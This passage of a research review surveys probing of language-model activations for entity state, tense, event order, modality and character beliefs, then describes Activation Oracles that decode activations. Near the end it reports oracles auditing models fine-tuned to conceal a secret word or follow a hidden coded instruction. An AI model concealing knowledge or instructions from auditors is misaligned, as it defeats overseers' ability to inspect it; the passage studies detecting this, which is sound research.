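These findings seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose probes recovered the current state of beakers and adventure games from BART and T5. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that later work traced most of the probes' accuracy to trivial cases that required no tracking, which explains part of the conflict. Assuming that nothing changed gives the right contents for most beakers. But this assumption never gets a whole set of beakers right, and the probes sometimes do, so BART and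 T5 must encode some changes.

The difference in architecture explains much of the rest. In the beaker texts, Li and colleagues decoded a beaker's final contents from the words that describe its initial contents, which is possible only because BART and T5, unlike GPT-style models, read a text in both directions. To get the state after each instruction, they also reran the encoder on the text up to that point. Their results show that an encoder can work out a state from a complete text, but not that it keeps a state and updates it after each instruction.

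Another difference is that the global probes were used to decode the locations of all objects from one activation, while Li and colleagues read each item at its own mentions. A GPT-style model could also spread the world state over the text, storing each fact at the latest phrase about it. In the adventure games, the last mention of an item was more informative than the first. For T5, the probe got the whole state right in 59 percent of cases from last mentions and 52 percent from first mentions. This explanation is less convincing for the box texts, because the researchers could not decode the updated contents from the phrases that describe each operation.

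Training also affects the results. When Li and colleagues skipped fine-tuning T5 on the beaker texts, the share of whole states that their probe got right fell from 14 to 4 percent. The clearest evidence for state tracking in GPT-style models also comes from specially trained models. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) trained or fine-tuned transformers to follow rearrangements of a few objects and output the resulting order after each one.

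These models learned to combine the rearrangements in groups. For example, swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two has the same effect as one larger rearrangement: the first object goes to third place, the second to first, and the third to second. If $a_t$ is rearrangement number $t$, the activation at that token in layer $\ell$ encodes the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ rearrangements:

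$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1} \cdots a_t$$

Eight rearrangements then need three layers instead of eight. Some of the models used a variant that first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. Neither method simulates the rearrangements step by step. Before the last combining layer, a readout would find the effect of a stretch of text ("whatever was first is now third") but not the current state, which appears only once the combined group includes the first rearrangement.

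The box study offers a plausible reason for the difference. Its operations name both the object and the box, so a model can track Box 1 using only the phrases that mention it. "Swap the first and third objects" doesn't name the objects, and its result depends on every earlier swap, so this shortcut fails. Models may try a similar shortcut even in their written reasoning. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), models given swaps often separated the updates by entity and worked through them out of order.

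Even larger models fail after very few rearrangements when they have no special training and cannot write out their reasoning. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B for the result of two successive rearrangements of five items. The model was right in 96 of 100 cases when it wrote out intermediate steps, but in only 3 of 100 when it had to answer directly. Its direct answers usually repeated the latest rearrangement. A theoretical result suggests that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot follow such rearrangements over inputs of every length, but this cannot explain a failure after only two rearrangements.

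Models carry a running state without special training in at least one setting. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* used random sequences in which the best prediction of each next token depends on the current hidden state of the process generating them. Probes for that state worked at token positions beyond 15,000, although the prompt contained no question. In the box texts, however, a model can predict most tokens without tracking where everything is, so it may track a state only when the next token depends on it. The comparison is loose, because recent tokens may be enough to estimate the hidden state of a random process, while the contents of a box can depend on a sentence far back. The probes were also fitted separately to each sequence.

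Architecture could also matter. Recurrent networks pass a state from each token to the next by design. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these networks could follow rearrangements written as code, while transformers still failed.

A model could answer questions about a changing situation correctly without keeping a running state. Drożdż and Heilbron tested people and models on short stories in which characters move objects around. A model with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people, and two models with around 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes, even in the most complex stories. The results held for invented words as well as familiar objects, so word associations cannot explain them. But each question was about where one object ended up, so a model could answer by looking up that object's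 latest move.

A GPT-style model may therefore have no complete world state to read before someone asks a question. Asking about each box in turn would give the local probes something to read, but they would be reading at a token where the model is about to name the contents. A readout there may reproduce the model's mistakes, including those caused by the remove tag.

### Reading changes instead of states

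A readout could instead recover each change from the phrase that describes it, then compute the current state from those changes. The 700 probes in the box study already do the first step for removals. Lee built a system that does both steps for rearrangements of five items. A small classifier reads each rearrangement from a middle layer of a frozen Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, and a lookup table outside the model combines the rearrangements.

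In the first test, the classifier read every event correctly in all 299 texts, each with 43,687 events. In a repeat with new texts, it made one mistake, at event 278 of one text, and every later state in that text was wrong. To limit the effect of such mistakes, the system can keep several possible states whenever the classifier's two highest scores are close. In a replay of 24 errors from other models, this prevented the system from reporting any wrong state as certain, but it also left between 74 and 99.7 percent of positions in the long texts without a certain state.

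These texts all use a fixed format, and reading changes from ordinary prose is evidently much harder. On 500 comments from an issue tracker, a separately adapted model with 4 billion parameters recovered the recorded value in 69 percent of cases, while guessing based on how often each value occurs was right in 61 percent.

A readout that uses an external table can also be wrong about the model even when it is right about the text. For the text about the hat, the table would keep the hat in Box 3, while CodeLlama-13B usually leaves it out. A monitoring log should therefore show which facts were decoded from activations and which the readout derived.

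### Tense and aspect

Tense locates an event before, at or after the time of speaking. Aspect describes how the event unfolds, for example whether it is complete ("Greg has trained Laura") or in progress ("Greg is training Laura"). English combines three tenses with four aspects.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, looked for both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 1,543 labelled sentences, each with a single combination of tense and aspect, and tested their probes on 281 others. The probes read a scaled sum of the activations at all $N$ tokens of a sentence:

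$$h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

The best probes in both models reached F1 scores of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. But scores were already above 0.9 at the embedding layer, before any attention takes place. A probe can score that high by detecting words such as "will" and "has", so the high scores are weak evidence of how the models process time.

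The geometry and the interventions are more informative. In Llama, the directions for tense and aspect were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.02). When the models wrote a sentence of their own, adding a tense direction produced the intended tense in 94 percent of cases for Llama and 96 percent for Qwen. Aspect was harder to control, with success rates of 66 and 51 percent. Success fell to between 18 and 73 percent when the models had to repeat or transform a given sentence. Klerings and colleagues judged the results with their own probes, so these figures partly depend on the same clues in the wording.

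A readout must attach each tense to the right proposition, so a tense direction for the whole sentence is not enough. For example, "Greg was a nurse and Laura is a physicist" and "Greg is a nurse and Laura was a physicist" contain the same words and the same two tenses. Sentences with a single tense cannot test whether a readout tells such pairs apart. The 12 categories also do not include a separate one for "used to", so they cannot show whether a model distinguishes "Greg used to be a nurse" from "Greg was a nurse".

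The context signal that Steele, Wen and Han found for present and past colours offers a partial answer. A readout might use such a signal to attach a time to a value, if the signal appears before any question about the value.

### Order in the text and order of events

Texts often describe events out of order. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 360 stories and labelled how every pair of events relates in time. In 24 percent of the pairs where one event clearly precedes the other, the story tells the later event first. To study how a model encodes chronology, one therefore has to vary it separately from the order of mention:

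| | The training happened first | The move happened first |
|---|---|---|
| **The text mentions the training first** | Greg trained Laura before he moved to Peru. | Greg trained Laura after he moved to Peru. |
| **The text mentions the move first** | Greg moved to Peru after he trained Laura. | Greg moved to Peru before he trained Laura. |

A probe for order of mention should have the same output across each row, and one for chronology should have the same output down each column. Predicting the chronology requires combining the order of mention with the word used, "before" or "after".

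Most work on time in activations concerns position in the text. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 70B version a full detective novel, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked which came first. Accuracy rose with the distance between the passages and reached at least 70 percent for distant ones. People who had recently read the novel showed the same pattern.

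In each model, one attention head in particular retrieves a code for where a passage first occurred when the model processes that passage a second time. The code lies along a single direction, which the researchers found using a list of random nouns. Removing this direction from the head's output lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 percent, to near chance. In the 8B model, strengthening it by a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9 percent.

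When Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, accuracy barely changed. The code therefore tracks where a passage appears in the text, regardless of the plot. For a flashback, a readout based on this head would give the wrong order of events.

Models can also encode how long ago something changed in the text. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and change topic every four. They tested whether ten models encode the number of sentences since the last change of each kind. This number had three possible values, so chance accuracy was 33 percent. Probes were 84 to 96 percent accurate for the language and 40 to 53 percent for the topic.

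The two counts are largely separable. Removing the plane that carries the language count eliminated 84 percent of the probes' advantage over chance for language, but only 3 percent for topic. This suggests that one activation can hold several time values at once, as it would have to for a text that describes several events. But shifting the language count in the activations changed the decoded value and had no consistent effect on the models' predictions. The counts may be present without the models using them to make these predictions.

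In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) address a related problem with sparse autoencoders, which implicitly treat the concepts at each token as independent of those at earlier tokens. In the models they studied, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance in an activation. Their alternative splits each activation into a part that is predictable from the context and a part that is new. The predictable part divides stories into events, which could help a readout find where one event ends and the next begins, but it doesn't show which event happened first.

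The closest evidence on "before" and "after" comes from models that take audio as input. Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, played recordings with two sounds, such as footsteps and a vacuum cleaner, to three such models and asked which came first. In the middle layers, the activation at a sound's name in the question encodes roughly when that sound occurred. To isolate this code, the researchers divided 30-second recordings into short intervals and averaged over the sounds in each interval $k$, after subtracting the mean activation $\mu_c$ for each type of sound $c$:

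$$\tau_k = \operatorname{mean}\left(h - \mu_c \mid \text{the sound occurs in interval } k\right)$$

The averages form a curve from early to late. Moving a sound's activation along this curve reversed 71 to 84 percent of the answers that disagreed with the intended direction. It did not reliably change the times that the models gave in seconds, so this representation seems to support rough ordering better than exact timing.

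A readout of event order would need this kind of code, because the code belongs to a particular event and affects the answer. But the sounds in a recording come in the same order as the events. It remains unclear whether language models form an equivalent code from text, which can describe events out of order.

Models seem to have more trouble when a text mentions events out of order. Sakhawat and colleagues asked five models to reconstruct the full timeline of each story, and the models failed most on flashbacks where both the story and the accompanying list of events put the later event first. *Burn After Reading* (2025) found a similar pattern. Models that process images did better with "before" and "then", which let a sentence follow the order of events, than with "after" and "earlier", which reverse it. A model that relied partly on the order of mention would make such errors.

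### What a time-stamped proposition would contain

Consider "Greg used to be a nurse. He trained Laura before he quit." A readout could give each fact an interval with a start $s$ and an end $e$. Let interval 1 be the time when Greg was a nurse and interval 2 the time when he trained Laura. The output would be

$$\mathrm{WorksAs}(\text{Greg}, \text{nurse}) \text{ during } [s_1, e_1], \qquad \mathrm{Trained}(\text{Greg}, \text{Laura}) \text{ during } [s_2, e_2]$$

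$$e_2 < e_1 < \text{now}$$

The last line means that the training ended before Greg stopped being a nurse, and that both are over. It doesn't specify when either began. A readout therefore needs only the comparisons that the text supports, not dates.

Allen's interval algebra, which Sakhawat and colleagues used for their labels, distinguishes 13 relations between intervals. Besides "before" and "after", these include one event taking place during another and two events partly overlapping ($s_1 < s_2 < e_1 < e_2$). The models they tested almost never identified partial overlaps correctly, so a readout might begin with simple precedence and containment.

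The parts of such an output have very different support:

| Part | In the example | Closest evidence from activations | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | WorksAs(Greg, nurse) | Propositional probes recover simple facts about two people. | A test on facts about the past |
| Tense | $e_1 < \text{now}$ | Two models have directions for the tense of a whole sentence. | Attaching each tense to the right fact |
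| Change | Greg is no longer a nurse. | Models tag removed objects in texts about boxes. | A tag that applies to one person or box only |
| Event order | $e_2 < e_1$ | Text models encode order of mention, and audio models encode the order of sounds. | Chronology that differs from the order of mention |

The sentences about Greg's move to Peru would be a simple way to start on the last row. An experimenter could train a probe on the activations at the full stop of the two sentences that mention the training first, then test it on the two that mention the move first. A probe that had learned only to detect "before" and "after" would get both test sentences wrong, while one that had learned the order of events would get both right.

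## Modality: possible events, suppositions and reported beliefs

Propositional probes would probably turn both "Greg might be a nurse" and "Laura thinks Greg is a physicist" into plain facts about Greg's job. Research on language models uses the word "modality" for several things, and it helps to separate three questions:

| Question | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Could the event happen? | "Greg chilled the drink using ice" and "Greg chilled the drink using fire" |
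| Does the text present it as actual? | "Greg is a nurse" and "Greg might be a nurse" or "Suppose Greg is a nurse" |
| Whose view does the text report? | "Greg is a physicist" and "Laura thinks Greg is a physicist" |

The answers vary independently. For example, a fairy tale can present an impossible event as fact, and a witness can be wrong about an ordinary event.

### Possible worlds

Philosophers and linguists usually state these differences in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and a proposition is true at some worlds and false at others. "Greg is a nurse" depends only on the actual world, $w$. "Might" and "thinks" depend on other worlds too:

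$$\text{might } p: \quad p \text{ is true at some } v \in K(w)$$

$$\text{Laura thinks } p: \quad p \text{ is true at every } v \in B(w)$$

Here $K(w)$ contains the worlds compatible with what is known, and $B(w)$ contains those compatible with what Laura believes. Suppose Greg is a nurse in the actual world but a physicist in every world in $B(w)$. Then "Laura thinks Greg is a physicist" is true and "Greg is a physicist" is false. On Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's analysis of conditionals, "If Greg were a nurse, he would live in Peru" is true, roughly, if he lives in Peru in the worlds most like ours in which he is a nurse.

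The proposition about Greg's job stays the same throughout and only the set of worlds changes, so a readout needs both the proposition and a marker for the set. The three values that suffice for simple denials (affirmed, denied and open) are too few here, because "open" would cover both "Greg might be a nurse" and a text that never mentions his job.

English words don't match the markers one to one. "Greg may leave" can mean that he has permission to leave or that he will possibly leave. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) studied this ambiguity for "may" and "must" in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and leaves open whether larger models could resolve it without rich context. Many phrases can also express the same possibility. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists "it is possible that", "there's a chance" and "might have been" alongside "might".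 These are not always interchangeable, since "Greg might have been a nurse" can also mean that he isn't one but could have become one. Words such as "probably" express degrees of certainty, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) treats them as operators in their own right. A readout would need some measure of how likely the worlds are to handle "probably", because "some" and "every" are too coarse.

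### Probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

The clearest results from activations concern whether a described event could happen. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used four categories:

| Category | Chilling a drink using … | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | possible and common |
| Improbable | snow | possible but uncommon |
| Impossible | fire | violates a law of nature |
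| Inconceivable | yesterday | makes no sense in any possible world |

They studied 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families, the largest with 13 billion parameters. For two categories, such as probable and impossible, they took pairs of sentences that differ only in the final phrase. As with the negation directions, they averaged the differences in activation over $N$ pairs, with $r_+$ and $r_-$ taken at the two full stops:

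$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_+^{(i)} - r_-^{(i)}\right)$$

They call this average a modal difference vector. It classifies a new pair correctly if

$$r'_+ \cdot \bar{v} > r'_- \cdot \bar{v}$$

The rule ranks two sentences against each other. It has no threshold, so it can't label a sentence on its own.

All the difference vectors came from one dataset, in which the impossible events break physical laws and the inconceivable ones put an abstract noun where the verb needs a concrete one. The researchers then tested the vectors on three other datasets with different kinds of violation, such as "Someone is about to be born with 2 wings" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors were at least as accurate as sentence probability for every pair of categories, and sometimes much more accurate. One dataset is designed to make sentence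 probability a poor guide to whether a sentence makes sense. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense, but "microscope" is associated with "research", while replacing it with "traveler" gives a sentence that makes sense but is unexpected. Sentence probability was systematically wrong on such pairs, while the vectors were reliable.

The vectors were less accurate in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, where sentence probability separated probable from inconceivable events better than they did. The distinctions appeared in a consistent order as model size, training time and layer depth increased. The first was between inconceivable events and all others, followed by probable versus impossible, probable versus improbable, and finally improbable versus impossible events.

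### What output probabilities show

Output probabilities do contain some of this information. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote the sentences that later supplied the difference vectors. They measured the surprisal of each ending $c$ after its beginning $x$, averaged over the tokens in the ending:

$$S(c \mid x) = -\log P(c \mid x)$$

In three GPT-2 models and two Llama-3 models, average surprisal rose steadily from probable to improbable, impossible and inconceivable endings. A baseline that counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories, so phrase frequency alone does not explain the models' results. The sentences compared were identical up to the ending, which removes much of the noise and may explain why probabilities worked better here than on the more varied pairs that Lepori and colleagues used.

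People don't seem to rely on likelihood alone to tell impossible events from inconceivable ones. When Hu and colleagues asked people to rate likelihood from 0 to 100, impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, which was not a statistically significant difference. But in a sorting task, people put 63 percent of the impossible events and 83 percent of the inconceivable ones in the expected category. In the models, the difference vector for these two categories correlated mainly with how easy people found a sentence to picture.

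The vectors also match people's uncertainty. Lepori and colleagues measured how far each sentence's activation lies along three difference vectors and used these numbers to predict how people would classify the event. The table gives some of their examples from Gemma-2-9B. The last two columns show the predicted share of people who would call the event possible.

| Someone is about to … | People who said "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
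|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

It is less clear whether models use these directions. In a preliminary test, Lepori and colleagues added the vectors to the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 sentences. Adding the vector for impossible events changed Gemma's completions of "Someone fed the child with a" from "spoon" and "bottle of milk" to "video game" and "snake". On average, the continuations became more surprising in the expected order. However, the test compared them only with continuations produced without any intervention. A random vector of the same length might also have made the text stranger, so attributing the effect to modality would require that control.

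### Plausibility is not an operator

Difference vectors grade the event that a sentence describes. They don't show that a model represents "might" or "if" as an operator, because the sentences that define them contain neither. The two things come apart in a simple design:

| | Probable event | Impossible event |
|---|---|---|
| **Presented as fact** | Greg chilled the drink using ice. | Greg chilled the drink using fire. |
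| **Presented as possible** | Greg might have chilled the drink using ice. | Greg might have chilled the drink using fire. |

Lepori and colleagues' vectors separate the columns, which differ in plausibility, but a readout also needs to separate the rows. Plausibility doesn't help with Greg's job, because being a nurse is equally plausible whether he is one, might be one or is one only in Laura's opinion.

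There is little evidence on modal words themselves, and some of it is weak. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature that responds to hypothetical phrasing, most strongly at "have" after "would" and less strongly for "would be" and "could have". Strengthening the feature makes a model write hypothetical statements, even after a factual opening such as "Photosynthesis is characterized by". The feature evidently affects the style of the output, but its activity at "have" doesn't show which proposition is hypothetical.

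Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, compared "must" with "might" and "should" with "could" in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. A typical prompt has a blank in "Governments and technology companies … do more" and offers the choice "A) Must B) Might". They appended "A" to one copy of the prompt and "B" to the other, then measured the distance between the two activations at the last token. The distance grew from layer to layer, and they conclude that deeper layers encode uncertainty. But this doesn't show that the models encode "might", because the two prompts differ only in the appended letter. The activations would differ even if the options were "Paris" and "Rome", and the distance could grow just because activations tend to get longer in later layers.

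### One marker for many contexts

The best evidence on whether a text presents something as actual comes from the colour texts of Steele and colleagues. In one, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. The texts also cover dreams, films, beliefs, past times, hypotheticals and "possibly". Linguists disagree about how to treat such contexts. Formal semantics gives beliefs, hypotheticals and past times different operators because they support different inferences. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead described them all as "mental spaces", partial situations that a text sets up and in which a familiar object can have different properties.

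Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that controls which colour the model names. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping four learned dimensions made the model name the colour from the alternative context in every held-out case. Swapping a single random direction did so in 58 percent of cases, because any such swap can carry over some of the colour itself. The relevant effect is therefore the difference between the two rates.

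They then applied a subspace trained on one kind of context to the others and expressed the result as

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{f_{\text{other}} - f_{\text{random}}}{f_{\text{own}} - f_{\text{random}}}$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that changed as intended. A value of 1 would mean that the subspace works as well on the other contexts as on its own. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the standard for a shared mechanism, which Falcon3 only just met. The code is also fairly abstract. In Qwen and Pythia, a direction that separates "in reality" from "in the movie" transferred between properties as different as hair, wealth and size.

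This is encouraging for a readout, because one detector might identify values that aren't simply current facts, without a separate detector for every phrase that can introduce such a context. It might be less good at distinguishing the contexts. Probes transferred well between similar contexts, such as "possibly" and "if things were different" (0.89 to 0.92), and less well between dissimilar ones (0.53 to 0.76), so the code preserves at least broad classes. But "if things were different, the cup would be green" normally implies that the cup isn't green, whereas "possibly, the cup is green" leaves this open. A readout that treated the two alike would turn an open possibility into a denial, or the reverse.

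The design pairs "In reality, the cup is blue" with "Possibly, the cup is green". These sentences nearly contradict each other, because people mostly use "possibly" when they don't know the answer. The experiment shows that a model can link a second colour to the word "possibly", but it doesn't test the ordinary case, in which the text gives no actual colour.

Possibility also caused the one clear failure when Steele and colleagues combined contexts. Capable models correctly separated what someone "used to believe" or "no longer believes" from what the person believes now. They often failed on a text where someone believes the cup is red and "might believe" it is blue. Only 4 to 62 percent of answers about the possible belief were right, and most errors gave the colour the person actually believes the cup to be. The text may again be part of the problem, since it is odd to speculate about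 what someone believes after stating it.

There is some evidence of structure in the combinations that the models did handle. With "used to believe", the subspace that holds the colour is largely the same as for a present belief, but a different subspace selects the past belief. These experiments, on instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, show that the combination has its own marker, but not whether one could recover "past" and "belief" from it separately.

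The marking may also be hard to read later in the text. When a text gave two objects different colours in reality and in a painting, probes at a later mention of one object recovered its colours only 7 to 9 percentage points better than the other object's. The advantage disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. The researchers conclude that the model looks the colour up again when needed instead of keeping it in a lasting store.

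### How models work out a character's beliefs

A text often conveys what someone believes without a word such as "thinks". Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how language models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, process short stories of this kind. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what a character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character neither filled it nor saw it filled.

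The mechanism they found depends on lookbacks. The model copies one piece of information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token works as an address and the copy at the later token as a pointer. When the two match, attention at the later token fetches whatever the earlier token stores beside the address. To answer "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", the model uses two lookbacks in sequence:

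1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the characters and objects encode their order. Bob is the first character and the bottle is the first object.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activation at "beer" contains this information about Bob and the bottle as an address, and beside it the information that beer is the first drink.
3. The question brings the order of "Bob" and "bottle" to the last token as a pointer. It matches the address at "beer", so the last token receives "first drink".
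4. Between layers 52 and 56, "first drink" serves as a pointer in turn, and the last token fetches the word "beer".

The researchers tested the final lookback on a story whose answer was "coffee", the second drink. They replaced the activation at the last token with one from another story, whose answer was "tea", the first drink there. After layer 56, the replacement made the model answer "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those layers, the inserted activation must therefore have carried a position in the order and not yet a word.

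Sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" add another lookback, which lets the model include what Carla did in Bob's beliefs. In layers 10 to 23, replacing the activations of this sentence with those from a story where the character can see changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink. After layer 31, replacing the activations of the question had the same effect. Between these ranges, the researchers had to replace both, as expected if an address in the sentence has to match a pointer in the question.

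Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct work the same way. None of the three models consistently solved stories with three characters when the answer depended on who could see whom, so the mechanism has limits even in simple texts.

In these stories, each character either has the right belief or has none, so the model never has to keep a false belief separate from the truth. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same lookbacks in BigToM, an existing benchmark that includes false beliefs, but the information was in different subspaces. A readout fitted to one set of stories would therefore probably not work on the other.

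The results also don't point to a list of beliefs that a readout could inspect before a question is asked. The activations at "beer" connect the drink to Bob and the bottle, but the model seems to work out who believes what only after the question. The same problem arises with the contents of boxes.

### A false belief beside the truth

In their companion study, Steele and colleagues used texts in which a belief does conflict with reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is".

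At the colour word, they found a subspace that controls the answer about Anna's belief. When they applied it to the question about reality, it had 87 to 95 percent of its normal effect in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They call it a value slot because it holds a colour without marking whose colour it is. The models use this slot both for beliefs that the text states and for beliefs they have to infer from what a character saw, so a readout of the slot could in principle cover both.

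At the end of the question, one subspace selects the belief and another selects reality. When the researchers copied these subspaces from a text about another object in another colour, the model switched between the believed and the real colour of the original cup. It never named the colour from the other text, which shows that the subspaces don't simply carry a colour. The model also uses these subspaces in normal operation. Removing the belief subspace from OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96 percent to zero.

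The slot is only part of the activation at the colour word, though. A linear probe on the whole activation at that word perfectly separated belief clauses from reality clauses in layers 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The marking is therefore available at the word itself, and a propositional readout could look for it there if it reads more than the slot.

The probe already works in layer 1, so it may only be detecting words such as "believes" or "in reality", which a single round of attention can pick up from earlier in the sentence. One could check this by testing the probe on "Laura thinks quickly. Greg is a physicist." A probe that only detects a nearby "thinks" would wrongly treat the second sentence as Laura's belief.

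With the neutral ending "The cup is", the models gave the real colour in 75 to 100 percent of cases. The texts always stated a real colour, though, so this default may not stop a readout from returning a belief as fact when the text gives only the belief. For example, "Laura thinks Greg is a physicist" mentions no other job, so a lookup algorithm would have only *physicist* to attach to Greg.

### When a supposition becomes a fact

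A marker at the attribute would catch the simplest errors, such as returning WorksAs(Greg, nurse) for "Greg might be a nurse". Other sentences show what else a readout would have to handle:

| Text | Tempting output | What the text supports |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose Greg is a nurse. He lives in Peru. | WorksAs(Greg, nurse), LivesIn(Greg, Peru) | On one reading, both hold only within the supposition. |
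| If Greg is a nurse, Laura is a physicist. | WorksAs(Greg, nurse), WorksAs(Laura, physicist) | The second follows from the first, but neither is stated as a fact. |
| Greg is a physicist, Laura thinks. | WorksAs(Greg, physicist) | Laura believes it. |
| Laura knows that Greg is a physicist. | WorksAs(Greg, physicist) | Laura believes it, and it is a fact. |

In the first text, nothing in "He lives in Peru" marks it as a supposition. The model would have to carry the marking over from the previous sentence, and the reader has to judge where the supposition ends. Steele and colleagues' texts name the context again in each clause, so they can't show whether activations carry a marking forward.

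Marking both propositions in a conditional as hypothetical would prevent the worst error but lose most of the content. "If Greg is a nurse, Laura is a physicist" and "If Laura is a physicist, Greg is a nurse" would have the same output. A readout has to record which proposition is the condition, much as it has to record who is the agent in a relation. The standard hypothetical in the colour texts, "if things were different", doesn't specify the condition. Steele and colleagues also used some conditionals with a definite condition, such as "if the lights were on", but they tested which colour the model gives, not whether its activations mark one proposition as the condition for another.

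In the third text, "Laura thinks" comes after "physicist", so a probe at "physicist" would miss it, just as it would miss a later denial. The last text should not trigger a warning, because "knows" normally presents the belief as true. Steele and colleagues varied the wording of the belief with "reckons" and "is convinced", which leave open whether the person is right. A detector trained on such verbs could wrongly withhold a fact that the text asserts.

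A model may mark a proposition correctly but not use that marked version when it reasons. In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave models a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, one subspace changed the colour the model reported in every case but never changed the recipient. Another changed the recipient in every case and the reported colour in only 32 percent. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the first subspace also changed the recipient about half the time. If suppositions work the same way, a readout could show that Greg's job is only hypothetical while the model later draws conclusions as if it were a fact. Detecting this would require changing the marking during a run and checking whether the model's conclusions change as well as its answers about the text.

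## Decoders that describe activations in ordinary language

Unlike a set of probes, a method that produces ordinary English can express any operator. For example, it could output "Greg is not a nurse", "Most nurses live in Peru" or "Greg might have been a nurse". Activation Oracles answer questions about activations, natural language autoencoders describe them without being asked a question, and the J-lens lists single words, which can include "not" and "might". However, an output can contain the right operator by luck or because the decoder inferred it itself.

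### Asking a second model about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a language model to take activations as input and answer open-ended questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained such models on a wider mixture of tasks and tested them on problems very different from their training tasks.

An Activation Oracle is a further-trained copy of the model under study, which is called the target. Suppose the target reads "They played soccer yesterday" and an experimenter stores its activations at three tokens. The oracle receives a separate prompt with the layer number, three placeholder tokens, and a question such as "Is this statement in the present tense?" After the oracle's second layer, the experimenter adds each stored activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

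$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The oracle isn't given the sentence itself. It receives the direction of the target's activation but not its size, because the scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h_i$.

The training activations came from layers 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through the target, and the main tests used the middle one. The training set had about a million examples:

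| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answer questions about the instructions given to an assistant, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions about truth, sentiment, tense, entailment and three other properties |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the tokens just before or just after those whose activations it receives |

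Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Claude Haiku 3.5, using a somewhat different training recipe for the Claude model. They then applied the oracles to versions of these models with hidden knowledge. One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the model received a hidden instruction in coded form, and the oracle recovered it in 59 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind.

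The oracle's wrong answers look just like its correct ones. It was not trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it often guesses.

### Reconstructing the text

A decoder could recover the input text from the activations and answer from that text. Its answer would be right but would reveal nothing about how the target model had interpreted the text.

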